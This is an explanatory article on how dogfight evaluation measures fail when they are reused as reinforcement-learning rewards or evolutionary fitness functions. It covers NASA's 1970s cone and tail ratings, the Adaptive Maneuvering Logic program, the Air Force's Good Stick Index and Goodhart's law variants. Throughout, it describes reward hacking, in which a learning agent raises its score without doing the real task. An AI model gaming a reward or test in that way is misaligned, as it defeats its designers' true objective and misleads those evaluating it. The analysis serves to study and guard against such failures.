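# Evaluation scores used as training rewards or fitness functions for combat AI, and how they fail

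## How a dogfight is scored, and what changes when the score becomes the goal

A dogfight is a close-range fight between aircraft, usually within sight of one another. People who study dogfights, in the air or in simulators, need numbers to tell a good fighter from a poor one. Since at least the 1970s, many of those numbers have been based on how far apart the two aircraft are and which way each one points. Engineers now also give learning programs the same numbers to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. In evolutionary search, many candidate programs compete, and a number called the fitness function determines which survive and are copied for the next round. Either kind of program may raise its score by fighting better, but it may also find a way to do so that doesn't improve its fighting or even makes it worse.

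An evaluation measure is a number that people use to judge how well a pilot, aircraft or program fought. The true objective is what the designers want, such as winning with acceptable losses, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. Most evaluation measures in air combat are proxies, and Thomas and Uminsky argue in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020) that every metric is one.

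### The geometry of a one-on-one fight

A fighter's gun fires forward, so an aircraft behind its opponent can shoot without facing return fire. Pilots therefore manoeuvre to get behind the enemy, which is how *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes dogfighting. The pursuer must also avoid an overshoot, which means flying past the target and ending up in front of it. Position is a means to the aim of the fight, which *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021) describes as shooting down the other aircraft and avoiding being shot down.

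Three quantities describe the position at any instant. Range is the distance between the aircraft. The antenna train angle (ATA) is the angle between an aircraft's nose and the line to its opponent, so at 0° the aircraft points straight at its opponent. The aspect angle (AA) is the angle between the opponent's tail and the line between the two aircraft, so at 0° the aircraft is directly behind its opponent.

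Suppose Red is one kilometre due north of Blue, at the same height. Only the headings change from row to row:

| Position | Blue flies | Red flies | Blue's ATA | Blue's AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue behind Red | north | north | 0° | 0° |
| Head-on | north | south | 0° | 180° |
| Abeam (side by side) | east | east | 90° | 90° |
| Red chasing Blue | south | south | 180° | 180° |

Red's ATA is 180° minus Blue's AA, and Red's AA is 180° minus Blue's ATA. If Blue has an ATA of 30° and an AA of 60°, Red has an ATA of 120° and an AA of 150°, so Blue is plainly better off. The sides are level when Blue's two angles add up to 180°. In *Heuristic Approach to the Development of Ratings and Tactics*, a 1977 report for NASA, Hague drew this balance as a diagonal line on a graph of the two angles and proposed distance from the line as a gauge of advantage. The head-on and abeam positions both lie on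 the line, so this gauge gives them the same value. A pilot would treat them very differently, because both sides can shoot when head-on and neither can when abeam.

The names of the angles vary from paper to paper, and so sometimes do the zero points. Hague's "steering error" corresponds to the ATA and his "angle-off" to the AA. In *TempFuser* (2023), a study of learned flight manoeuvres, "angle-off" instead means the difference between the two headings, which is 0° in three of the four rows above and so cannot tell the hunter from the hunted. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) measures the aspect angle from one's own tail, so that a small value warns of an attacker behind. A reader who missed the switch would take the worst position in the table for the best. The safest check is the vector formula. Let **l** be the vector from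 one's own aircraft to the opponent, *d* its length, and **h** and **h**ᵒ vectors of length one along the two headings. Then, as in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024),

$$ATA = \arccos(\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{h}/d), \qquad AA = \arccos(\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{h}^{o}/d).$$

Simulators combine range and angle into a weapon engagement zone, the region where a weapon counts as effective. The zone in *TempFuser* is a two-degree cone that starts 500 feet ahead of the aircraft and ends at 3,000 feet. At the far end, one degree of aiming error shifts the line of fire by about 52 feet, roughly the length of a fighter. A score that rewards an ATA below 30° therefore rewards many positions from which a shot would miss.

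### Why evaluators score angles and not kills

A fight produces at most one result, at the end. Hague's example of a typical dogfight lasts forty seconds, so reading the angles ten times a second gives 400 readings. Unlike the result, those readings can show which turn lost the fight.

Results are also noisy. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) gives the cannon on one simulated aircraft a hit probability of 0.70 and the cannon on another 0.85, so a perfectly flown attack can end without a kill. Because of this randomness, comparing pilots by wins takes many fights. If one pilot wins 55% of even fights and another wins 50%, it takes about 400 fights for the difference to reach two standard errors, which is more practice fights than anyone flies to grade one pilot.

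Hague used a geometric rating for an aircraft designer's reasons. One airframe may carry many different weapons, and he wanted to rate how well it manoeuvres whichever of them it carries. Reliable kill probabilities are often missing early in a design. The steering error at any single firing opportunity also depends heavily on how the fight began, while a total over the whole fight depends on it less. He acknowledged that a geometric rating omits the pilot's skill and will to succeed, the details of the weapons, and luck in the starting position or the quality of the opponent. These omissions are tolerable when comparing two airframes on paper, because the simulated pilots follow the same rules whatever the rating turns out to be.

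### One number, three uses

Problems start when the score begins to influence how pilots fly. Suppose Blue earns one point for every second it spends close behind Red with its nose on the target. A kill earns 20 more points and ends the fight, which otherwise ends after 60 seconds. Two pilots each get behind Red at once. One holds position for ten seconds and shoots Red down, scoring 30 points. The other stays there for the full minute without firing and scores 60.

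An evaluator who scores the pilots after their fights by the share of time each spent behind the opponent gives both 100%. The score doesn't distinguish them, but this does little harm because the evaluator can also see that only one fight ended with a wreck.

A reinforcement learning agent receives the points as it flies, and training pushes it towards the largest expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

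where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number that makes later rewards count for less. With no discount (γ = 1), the kill is worth 30 points and the endless chase 60, so training favours the agent that never fires. With a discount of 0.95 per second, the kill is worth 20.0 and the chase 19.1, and the preference flips. The designer may have picked the discount to make learning stable and never considered its effect on tactics.

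Evolutionary search needs only one number per candidate, at the end of its fights. If that number is the share of time spent behind the opponent, the two candidates tie, and the search doesn't favor the one that kills. If it is total points, the search copies the one that doesn't kill. The designer could instead use wins as the fitness and ignore the angles, but would then need to simulate more fights to average out the luck.

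Designers have a stronger reason to reward angles in reinforcement learning, because an untrained agent almost never shoots anything down and so learns almost nothing from a reward given only for kills. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe a simulated dogfighting contest that they helped to run in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their simulator gave a true score only when the fight was over. The usual remedy, they explain, is reward shaping, which adds frequent intermediate rewards that an expert thinks will guide the agent towards good play. They warn that it is "prone to incentivizing" behaviour that the designer never intended, and that it can keep an agent from the best tactics because the designer has already specified part of the solution. They preferred a curriculum, a series of fights that starts easy and grows harder until it matches the real task, so that the agent can achieve the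 final score early in training.

Many designers shape the reward anyway. *Research on Autonomous Maneuvering Decision of UCAV based on Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2019), on an unmanned combat aircraft, states the goal as gaining and keeping an advantageous position, shooting the enemy down and limiting the risk to oneself. Its reward, computed at every step, includes terms for speed advantage, height advantage, distance and angle. Doing well on any of these terms plausibly helps to shoot the enemy down, but an agent can collect the reward for it without doing so.

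### What search does to a correlation

Designers who reuse an evaluation measure as a reward often have good evidence for it. For example, an evaluator might record a hundred trained pilots and find that those who spend longer behind their opponents also win more. The finding is sound for those pilots, who learned from other pilots, want to live, and fire when they have a shot. Time behind the opponent predicts victory because of how they use that time, but the measure doesn't record any of those habits.

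A learning program starts without pilots' habits. It tries a very large number of behaviours, including many that no pilot would consider, and keeps whatever scores well. The hundred pilots are no guide to how the score relates to the result for behaviours that pilots don't try. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, reports that a high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation then drives behaviour into regions that the evidence behind the proxy barely covered. The survey also stresses that a proxy maps many different behaviours onto one score, and that the learner tends to settle on whichever of them is easiest to produce.

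A reward built from range, ATA and AA does not account for closing speed. Suppose two pursuers are each 2,000 feet from their targets, with an ATA of 5° and an AA of 10°. One has matched its target's speed and can stay there. The other is closing at 300 knots and will fly past in about four seconds, into its opponent's line of fire. Both receive the same reward at that instant. This matters little among trained pilots, who control their closing speed out of habit, but a learning agent will do so only if overshooting reduces its later reward.

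When an agent gets a high reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective, the outcome is usually called reward hacking. "Specification gaming" and "reward gaming" are closely related terms. An agent that flies into the ground because it has trained too little is not reward hacking, since its low reward correctly reflects its poor flying. To detect reward hacking, someone must compare the reward with something else, ideally a held-out measure, which is kept out of training and used only to check the result. If the reward rises while the held-out win rate falls, the proxy has failed. An imperfect proxy can still do its job, and that may be the case when both rise. Researchers have formally defined this distinction and measured it in controlled settings.

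### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general observation comes from central banking. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down, partly because financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of assets, according to an explanation that McIntyre (2000) quotes. Charles Goodhart, an economist who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, drew the lesson in a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, where he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies that paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law.

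The more familiar wording of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People have applied this version well beyond economics, to school tests, hospital waiting times and the American count of enemy dead in Vietnam. Goodhart called the law "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview that appears in Radix UK's *Big data*. The law describes a tendency, without specifying when a measure will fail, how badly or in what way.

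Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, consider a decision-maker who cannot observe the true goal *G* and so selects on a proxy *M*, for example by accepting only cases where *M* exceeds some threshold. They distinguish four ways in which the link between *M* and *G* can then fail.

The regressional variant requires only a noisy measure. If *M* is *G* plus random error, selecting for a high *M* selects for error as well as merit. A squadron that promotes whoever had the best score last month promotes partly for skill and partly for having met weak opponents. When skill and error are independent and follow bell curves with equal variance, a pilot who scores three units above average is, on average, only one and a half units above average in skill. A higher score still points to a better pilot, so the damage is mild, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider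 it unavoidable with any inexact measure. The damage can be worse without the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme merit, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes *M* to values at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that ordinary high scorers are fine, but optimising too hard produces something outside the typical range. More seconds behind the opponent usually mean more chances to shoot, but an agent that has spent every second of a full-length fight there has not shot the opponent down. The relationship can break down abruptly, so moderate scores may give no warning.

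Causal failure happens when someone intervenes to raise a proxy in a way that doesn't also advance the goal. The proxy and the goal may have gone together because one produces the other or because both have a common cause, and the intervention bypasses that link. A skilled pilot's nose comes onto the target because the pilot has already won the better position. An agent can reach the same small angle by using up all its airspeed to pull its nose around, but it doesn't gain the position and is left too slow to escape. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes the grades, which improves the numbers without anyone learning anything.

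The adversarial variant requires a second party that knows the proxy and arranges for high values of it to coincide with what that party wants. An opponent that knows its pursuer is seeking tail position can offer its tail, then brake hard so that the pursuer flies past into the opponent's gunsight. This manoeuvre is simple enough to write as a rule, and DeMay and colleagues describe scripted agents that could respond to an attacker from behind by slowing down to force an overshoot.

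These variants are less distinct than they look in the list. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together. They also classify as adversarial the cases in which an incentive changes an agent's goals and the agent then exploits the metric, which comes close to describing any reinforcement learner with a faulty reward. A critical reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use, and that regressional error does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has merit, because Goodhart described a relationship that broke under pressure, and in the simple regressional case the relationship holds. The variants can also be hard to tell apart from results alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned rewards for text, says that causal failure would look much like regressional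 failure in its experiments. Identifying the variant in a given dogfight generally requires watching what the agent did.

### An opponent who adapts

In air combat, the opponent can study an agent's behavior and adapt to it. Many other tasks have no such opponent. A robot learning to walk may exploit a flaw in its reward, but the floor does not change in response. McGrew, in *Real-time maneuvering decisions for autonomous air combat*, lists an agile, unpredictable and possibly human adversary among the reasons air combat is difficult to model and solve.

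The meaning of a score depends on the opponent. The simplest practice opponent that DeMay and colleagues built, "Zombie", flies straight and level at constant speed. Spending 80% of a fight behind Zombie shows far less skill than spending 80% of a fight behind an expert. A measure that predicts winning against one set of opponents may therefore not predict it against another, and a held-out measure taken only against the training opponents doesn't test how the agent performs against new ones.

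The measure can also become less useful even if the agent doesn't change. Selmonaj and colleagues define each agent's best policy relative to the policies of all the others. When the others are also learning, the environment is non-stationary, so an action that used to work may stop working. For example, holding a position behind the target may lead to kills until opponents learn to force overshoots. After that, time spent behind the target is less likely to lead to a kill, but the reward for it stays the same.

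A competent opponent can also make a proxy harder to exploit. It will punish an agent that collects angle points while flying slowly through its gunsight, which a passive target would never do. This is one reason to use self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. DeMay and colleagues trained each new agent against a store of past agents, favouring the more skilled as opponents, and added the new agent to the store once it won often enough. The variety matters because an agent that meets only one opponent can learn to beat only that opponent.

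Self-play corrects a faulty reward only as far as the opponent's training allows. Copies of an agent usually train on the same proxy reward, so they learn to exploit only the mistakes it penalizes. If taking fire never reduces either agent's reward, immediately or later, the two can train against each other indefinitely and neither will learn to avoid gunfire.

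## NASA's combat ratings of the 1970s: time with the opponent inside a cone

In his 1977 report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Hague, an engineer, defined a score for dogfights and then looked for tactics that would raise it. The fights were computer simulations between an advanced manned fighter and a remotely piloted vehicle (RPV), which could turn harder than the fighter.

### The cone rating and the tail rating

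The simplest of Hague's weapon-independent ratings is the percentage of the fight in which an aircraft keeps its opponent within 30° of its nose. For a fight of length *T*,

$$R_{\text{cone}} = \frac{100}{T}\int_0^T [\,ATA < 30^\circ\,]\,dt,$$

where the bracket equals 1 while the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Hague took the aircraft with the higher rating to be the winner. This was an assumption, and he did not check it against kills.

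Hague chose 30° after also adding up the time within 10° and within 20°. Over a wide range of simulated fights, the three totals stayed roughly in proportion, and he expected the widest cone to give the least sensitive measure. But the proportion held for aircraft that were steering to point their noses at the target. An aircraft that kept its nose 25° off the target for a whole fight would score 100 with the 30° cone and 0 with the 10° cone, and it would never have a shot with a fixed gun. Hague's steering rules would not lead an aircraft to fly like that, but a search that maximised time in the 30° cone could settle on it.

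Hague's other main rating also requires the aircraft to be within 30° of the opponent's tail:

$$R_{\text{tail}} = \frac{100}{T}\int_0^T [\,ATA < 30^\circ \text{ and } AA < 30^\circ\,]\,dt.$$

He wrote that combat studies for Ames were already using this version. He also sketched several alternatives. One divides the time an aircraft has its opponent in a 10° cone by the total for both aircraft. Another gives extra weight to the first firing opportunity. A third uses kill probabilities, which programs at Hague's company could estimate by replaying a recorded fight with different weapons. He warned that the best way to steer would depend on the weapon, so a fight flown with one steering rule might suit one weapon better than another.

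### Steering straight at the opponent

In Hague's example of a typical dogfight, each aircraft always accelerated as hard as it could along the line to the other. This produced a "scissors", in which the two aircraft repeatedly turn towards each other, cross and turn back. Every firing opportunity came at a large AA and a high closing speed, and neither aircraft got onto the other's tail. Hague wrote that such passes had a low probability of a kill.

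At every moment, the steering rule steered the aircraft to point its nose at the enemy, which is what the cone rating counts. Although the rule did not use the rating, its behaviour is some evidence of what a short-sighted optimiser of that rating would do.

Hague's remedy was lag pursuit, steering towards a point behind the opponent. The pursuer gives up an early, poor shot and moves behind the opponent for a better one. Hague reran the fight from the same even start with the RPV using lag pursuit, and within 31 seconds the RPV reached the fighter's tail and stayed there. The RPV's tighter turns helped, and Hague cautioned that more evenly matched aircraft would have to use lag pursuit with discretion.

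He based a set of rules for those aircraft on the graph of ATA against AA. An aircraft at a disadvantage steers straight at its opponent. Once it has the better angles, it switches to lag pursuit, giving up some of its advantage to get further behind the opponent. When that advantage is large enough, it steers straight at the opponent again.

The first version of these rules worked until the pursuer was close behind with its nose nearly on target, when the defender could often throw it off by moving sideways. Hague mostly fixed this by adding lead pursuit, which aims ahead of the opponent, for the last stage. He also had to control the throttle, because an aircraft with more thrust could speed up and be out-turned. When two aircraft pull the same sideways acceleration, the slower one turns faster, so an aircraft at 400 knots turns one and a half times as fast as it would at 600. Under Hague's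 rules, an aircraft throttles back only when it has the better angles, and then only to match its opponent's speed.

Hague's simulation program included a search routine that could vary many quantities at once, and he thought it could readily have devised tactics for reaching the tail. He chose trial and error because the work was preliminary and computer time was expensive, so an engineer examined and understood each failure before changing the rules. The finished rules put the RPV on its opponent's tail within a minute in every case he tried. This is good evidence that the rules achieve a tail position, but weaker evidence that they win fights, because Hague gave no kill results for the new tactics. The replay programs could have supplied a held-out measure.

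### What an automatic search would have chosen

In a hypothetical example, with numbers that are not Hague's, a search program compares two tactics for a 40-second fight. With the first, the aircraft makes repeated head-on passes and has its opponent in the 30° cone for a total of 16 seconds. With the second, it manoeuvres for 30 seconds while neither aircraft has the other in its cone, then spends the last 10 seconds on the opponent's tail.

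| Tactic | Own cone rating | Opponent's cone rating | Own tail rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on passes | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Manoeuvre, then tail attack | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A search that maximises the aircraft's own cone rating picks the head-on passes, even though the opponent can shoot back in each one. Hague's test for the winner compares the two aircraft, and it counts the passes as a draw and the tail attack as a win. Part of the mistake is therefore using only one side's rating as the fitness function.

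The length of the fight matters too. The tail attack needs 30 seconds of preparation however long the fight lasts, so its cone rating is 100(*T* − 30)/*T*. If the passes keep scoring 40, the two tactics tie in a 50-second fight, and the tail attack leads 75 to 40 in a two-minute fight. A researcher who simulated only long fights might miss the cone rating's failure in short ones.

The tail rating reverses the choice because the AA is close to 180° in a head-on pass, so that time doesn't count. But it makes the search harder to start. Early candidates that never get behind the opponent all score 0, so the scores don't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

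The tail rating also has loopholes. It sets no limit on range, so an aircraft that gets behind its opponent after 20 seconds and follows from five miles back scores 50, while one that takes 30 seconds but arrives within gun range scores 25. Killing the opponent can also lower the score. If the second aircraft fires after three seconds on the tail and ends the fight at 33 seconds, its rating is 9 instead of 25.

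### A program that flew by its score

NASA already had a program that used a positional score to choose its manoeuvres. *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) describes an automatic opponent for pilots in the Differential Maneuvering Simulator at NASA's Langley Research Center. Langley wanted an opponent that would fly the same way every time, so that differences between human pilots would not affect its comparisons of aircraft.

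The Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML) made a new decision every half-second to two seconds, in four steps:

1. It extended the opponent's path two to four seconds ahead, using three recent positions.
2. It predicted where its own aircraft would be after each of several trial manoeuvres, such as continuing the present turn, turning as hard as possible in a slightly different plane, or flying straight.
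3. It scored each predicted situation with a list of yes-or-no questions.
4. It flew the manoeuvre with the highest score.

The score was a weighted sum,

$$V = \sum_i w_i q_i,$$

with *q* equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The 1975 report lists fifteen questions. The first four ask whether the opponent is in front, whether one's own aircraft is behind the opponent, whether one can see the opponent, and whether the opponent is unable to see back. An aircraft directly behind its opponent gets four points from these questions, and each aircraft in a head-on pass gets two. Other questions deal with weapon range, closing speed, how fast the angle to the target is changing, and energy. Burgin and colleagues took the questions from training manuals, talks with fighter pilots, their own engineering judgement and the program's fights against people. They usually set every weight to one and had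 made no systematic attempt to find better values.

A further question, with a weight of −13, applied when the predicted altitude was below 300 feet, so a manoeuvre that earned all fifteen ordinary points would score only 2. A separate check could also interrupt the normal choice of manoeuvre and force the aircraft to pull out of a dive.

AML did not learn, and it compared only a handful of manoeuvres a few seconds ahead, so it had far fewer ways to exploit its score than a modern learning agent. Its problem in the first simulator tests, in 1972, was instead that it often flew too slowly to manoeuvre. The prediction step probably contributed, because it ignored thrust and drag, so a turn that used up the aircraft's speed could score as well as one that preserved it. The designers responded by adding a set of recovery manoeuvres for low speeds.

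One simulated fight between two nearly identical fighters, both flown by AML, closely resembles the constructed example. During a long scissors, each aircraft built up about 20 seconds in which it could have used its weapons, all in head-on passes. This time didn't indicate which aircraft was better placed, and the fight was still almost even. One aircraft then dropped behind the other and gained another 21 seconds of weapons time, and the combat pilot who wrote the commentary judged it the winner.

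### How the researchers counted wins

In December 1973, AML fought a Navy pilot who had flown about 150 missions over Vietnam, both using simulated F-4 fighters. The researchers scored the fight by "offensive time with advantage", the time a side spent behind the opponent's wings with the opponent ahead of its own, and the side with more of it won. This measure used the same two angles as Hague's tail rating but required both to be below 90° instead of 30°. Researchers later used similar measures to grade human pilots too.

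By this count AML won nine fights, lost four and drew two, but some of the results mean little. AML won one fight with 0.08 seconds of advantage to the pilot's zero. The pilot won another with 0.60 seconds to zero, although that fight ended because his own aircraft had gone into a spin. Spins cut short five of the fifteen fights. Excluding those five, AML still won seven and lost three. A few days later AML won ten fights, lost three and drew one against a NASA engineer with long experience of the simulator.

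The program also had an advantage unrelated to tactics. Its aircraft could roll quickly in a hard turn and stayed fully controllable at very low speeds, where a human pilot attempting the same thing in an F-4 was likely to spin. Burgin and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed giving both sides the same flight dynamics. In *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, Hankins (1979) tested two versions with identical decision logic, one with a very complete aerodynamic model and one with a much simpler model. Both "competed extremely well" against highly trained American fighter pilots, so the simplified flight model cannot account for all of AML's success.

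The researchers also used AML's internal score as a performance index, and reported each side's average for the fights against the engineer. A high average could show that AML was finding the positions its designers had programmed it to seek, but not whether those were the right positions. The wins described above are a slightly more independent check because they were determined by a different formula, but that formula also rewarded being behind the opponent.

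### Replacing the score with rules

*Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation* (Burgin and Sidor, 1988) describes a version of AML that no longer scored trial manoeuvres. The aircraft maker Northrop wanted to run AML on a minicomputer that was too slow to predict and compare several flight paths in real time, so the developers wrote IF–THEN rules that selected a manoeuvre directly.

The rules set where the aircraft aims based on ATA and AA. When both angles are small, it aims ahead of the opponent. Otherwise, it aims straight at the opponent if the angles add up to less than 90°, and behind the opponent if they add up to between 90° and 180°. Hague had arranged lead, direct and lag pursuit in much the same order. Separate rules set the throttle and how hard to turn, and avoiding the ground takes priority over everything else.

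Several studies had found that AML was good at getting behind an opponent but could not then aim precisely enough to use a gun. It could therefore keep accumulating time in a good position without being able to finish the fight. Burgin and Sidor also added a control system that points the nose directly at the target.

People who flew against the rule-based version also learned to predict it after a few sessions. The developers added three standard fighter manoeuvres, which the program chose partly at random when the situation allowed. A score taken only against opponents new to AML would not have revealed its predictability.

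The new version still needed a measure for judging fights, and Burgin and Sidor used

$$PI = 50\left(1-\frac{ATA}{180^\circ}\right)+50\left(1-\frac{AA}{180^\circ}\right),$$

measuring the first angle from the direction of flight, which is usually close to the direction of the nose. Learning agents later received rewards built from the same two angles. The index depends only on their sum. An aircraft with an ATA of 10° and an AA of 60° scores about 81 and, if it is close enough, meets the program's angular conditions for using a gun. With the two values swapped it still scores 81, but its nose points 60° away from the target. Burgin and Sidor knew of this kind of problem and called a score of 80 "necessary but not sufficient" for a gun-firing position. They also noted that the two angles are the same for aircraft flying side by side in one direction and for aircraft passing in opposite directions,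 and suggested adding the rate at which the line of sight turns.

The developers compared the old and new logic in eleven short fights from ten starting positions. Small changes in the starting angles led to very different outcomes, even when the starting index hardly changed, so they saw little promise in using the index to predict the winner. Both versions also turned so hard at the start that they quickly lost speed, a problem the developers had not solved after almost twenty years of work on AML. They concluded that testing needed well over a hundred starting positions and fights against highly skilled human pilots.

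In a separate NASA project, described in *Development of a Tactical Guidance Research and Evaluation System (TGRES)*, Goodrich and McManus kept AML's trial manoeuvres but scored them with values between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. An opponent in the centre of the weapon engagement zone therefore counted for more than one at its edge. The weights changed with the situation, for example between attacking and defending. But Goodrich and McManus wrote that their measures tended to favour the best move for the next moment and might not account for later harm, such as a severe loss of energy.

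The developers tested each change in 64 simulated fights, ran 320 more once the logic was stable, and then tested the program against human pilots. The simulated opponent usually kept to proven tactics, so the program could pass the simulated tests with serious gaps in its play. Human pilots tried unlikely manoeuvres that worked, and the developers changed the program to counter them.

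## The Good Stick Index: pilots whose scores rose without predicting who would win

In the 1970s the US Air Force also scored human pilots by angles and times. Student pilots who trained at an air combat simulator in Dallas received a Good Stick Index, a single number meant to measure their skill in one-on-one fights. (Pilots call a colleague who flies well a "good stick".) The Air Force's Tactical Air Command and the Vought Corporation, which supplied the simulator, chose four measurements that experienced pilots considered signs of skill and added them together. In *Air Combat Training*, Moore, Madison and colleagues (1979) then compared the index with the results of free fights, which Hague had not done for his ratings.

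### A week of training and a tournament

A class normally had eight students and three instructors and lasted from Monday to Friday. The simulator had two F-4 fighter cockpits, each inside a 16-foot dome with projected images of the horizon and the other aircraft. On Monday, after some time to get used to the controls, each student flew five scored runs against "canned" targets, which followed a preprogrammed path whatever the student did. In two runs the student tracked the target with the gunsight, and in the other three the target approached head-on. The students practised with instructors during the week and flew the scored runs again on Friday.

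The week ended with a tournament called the turkey shoot, which eliminated students after two losses. The two aircraft started head-on, 18,000 feet apart, at the same height and speed, and the pilots had three minutes before the simulator reset them. Head-on gun kills were prohibited, and a pilot who hit the ground or overstressed the aircraft lost. Beyond that, the rule sheet's advice was to "Lie, cheat, and steal, but keep your six clear", where "six" means the area behind one's tail. The index used no tournament data, so the tournament results could serve as a held-out measure.

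Moore and colleagues collected data from 89 students (90 in some of their tables) in 12 classes between April and June 1978. The students knew about the scoring sessions but not how the researchers intended to use the scores.

### The four components

The index combined two measurements from the tracking runs with two from the head-on runs:

- **Aiming error** is the average pointing error while the target is within 3,000 feet. The unit is the mil, about a thousandth of a radian, so an error of one mil misses by about one foot at a range of 1,000 feet.
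- **Pointing-angle advantage** is the percentage of a tracking run that the student spends in a favourable pointing position within 3,000 feet.
- **Offensive time** is the share of a head-on run in which the target is in front of the student's wings, at an ATA below 90°.
- **Time to first kill** is the number of seconds until the student first shoots down a head-on target with the gun or a heat-seeking missile.

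Offensive time is a looser measure than the one NASA's researchers used to count wins for their automatic opponent, because it doesn't require the aircraft to be behind its enemy. Two aircraft flying straight at each other are both on the offensive under the Dallas definition.

The designers wanted the four parts to count equally towards a total between 0 and 1,000. They occasionally adjusted the weights without documenting the changes. The equation in the scanned copy of the study cannot have produced its scores, because perfect results on all four parts would give only about 563 points, and the average student scored 630 on Friday. The reported scores are usable, but recalculating them from that equation would give wrong results.

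### Higher scores, but no separation between winners and losers

The average index rose from 450.5 on Monday to 629.7 on Friday. To find out what else the scores varied with, Moore and colleagues ran an analysis of variance on the nine classes that had a full eight students. The analysis gives a number, F, that compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. An F near 1 means the groups differ about as much as they would by chance. With this many students, an F above roughly 3.9 for the two days, or 2.7 for the four tournament ranks, would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

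| Measure | F between Monday and Friday | F between tournament ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 51.1 | 1.00 |
| Aiming error | 0.51 | 5.15 |
| Pointing-angle advantage | 24.5 | 1.01 |
| Offensive time | 47.2 | 0.64 |
| Time to first kill | 23.2 | 5.35 |

The overall index rose substantially over a week of training but did not distinguish students who did well in the tournament from those who did badly. The same was true of pointing-angle advantage and offensive time. Aiming error differed between tournament ranks but did not detectably improve, even though the syllabus included an hour of gun tracking. Only time to first kill both improved with training and differed between tournament ranks.

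Even the result for aiming error is less useful than its F suggests, because error did not rise steadily from first place to last. On Friday the winners and runners-up averaged about 30 mils. The students in third and fourth place averaged 43, and those in fifth and sixth 39. Those in the last two places, who were eliminated first, averaged 33, almost as good as the finalists.

The analysis of variance pooled both days. In Friday's data alone, a faster first kill and more offensive time each had a correlation of about 0.28 with a better placing, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in placing. Aiming error and pointing-angle advantage had correlations of 0.03 or less. So the measures from runs that began like a real fight were weakly related to winning fights, and those from the tracking runs were practically unrelated to it.

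Moore and colleagues also asked the chief instructor of each class to predict the order of finish just before the tournament, though they have no predictions for the first few classes. They compared those predictions with a simple ranking by Friday's index:

| Students to identify | By chance | Ranking by index | Chief instructors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner | 12.5% | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
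| The two finalists | 25% | 9 of 23 (39%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| The top half | 50% | 27 of 46 (59%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |

The 25% success rate in picking winners is twice the rate of guessing, but it comes from only three correct picks. Someone guessing at random in 12 classes of eight would get three or more right about 18% of the time. The index beat chance at picking finalists, and the instructors beat chance at picking the top half. Moore and colleagues found no statistical difference between the index and the instructors and counted this in the index's favour, but it is weak support because neither could reliably pick the winner.

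### Improving the weights after the fact

According to the study's summary, better weights raised the accuracy from 25% to 75% and then to about 80%. Moore and colleagues obtained these figures with discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measurements that best separates two groups, here the winners and everyone else.

The figures are not comparable because the 25% came from naming one student per class, whereas the new rules could name any number of probable winners. The rule based on the four components correctly identified 9 of the 12 winners, which gives the 75%, but it also labelled 32 of the 78 other students as winners. Picking 41 of the 90 students at random would identify between five and six winners on average.

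For the 80% figure, the researchers started with more than 80 measurements and kept the 40 that correlated best with tournament rank. The program then selected 11 of those to separate 12 winners from 77 other students. The rule found 10 of the winners and wrongly picked 9 other students, so it classified 87.6% of the students correctly. But predicting that nobody would win would have been right for 86.5% of them. With so many measurements to choose from and so few winners, some combination was likely to fit well by chance.

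Moore and colleagues tested the rules on students who had played no part in making them, using records of 30 students from four earlier classes. The four-component rule for winners classified 21 of the 30 correctly, or 70%, compared with 61% in the study's own classes. Only four of the students were winners, so predicting that nobody would win would have been right for 87% of them. The success rates of this rule and the component rule for the top half of the class did not differ significantly from those in the original data, but the rates for the rules that predicted finalists and placed students in quarters did. The 80% rules were never tested on other students, because the older records lacked the extra measurements. Two later classes could not be used either, because some of their matches had ended with both students eliminated after a mid-air collision.

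### Whether this was Goodhart's law

Scores rose by 40% in a week but did little to predict who would win, which looks like a measure that became less reliable as students worked to raise it. In four classes, Moore and colleagues held an extra scoring session on Wednesday. The average for those 27 students rose from 362 on Monday to 547 on Wednesday and 607 on Friday, while the standard deviation fell from 148 to 102 and then 105. The researchers thought that students were "calibrating their performance responses" to what they expected the preprogrammed targets to do. A student can learn when such a target will turn, but that doesn't help against a classmate. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification this would be a causal failure, since practice would raise the score without improving the skill it was meant to measure.

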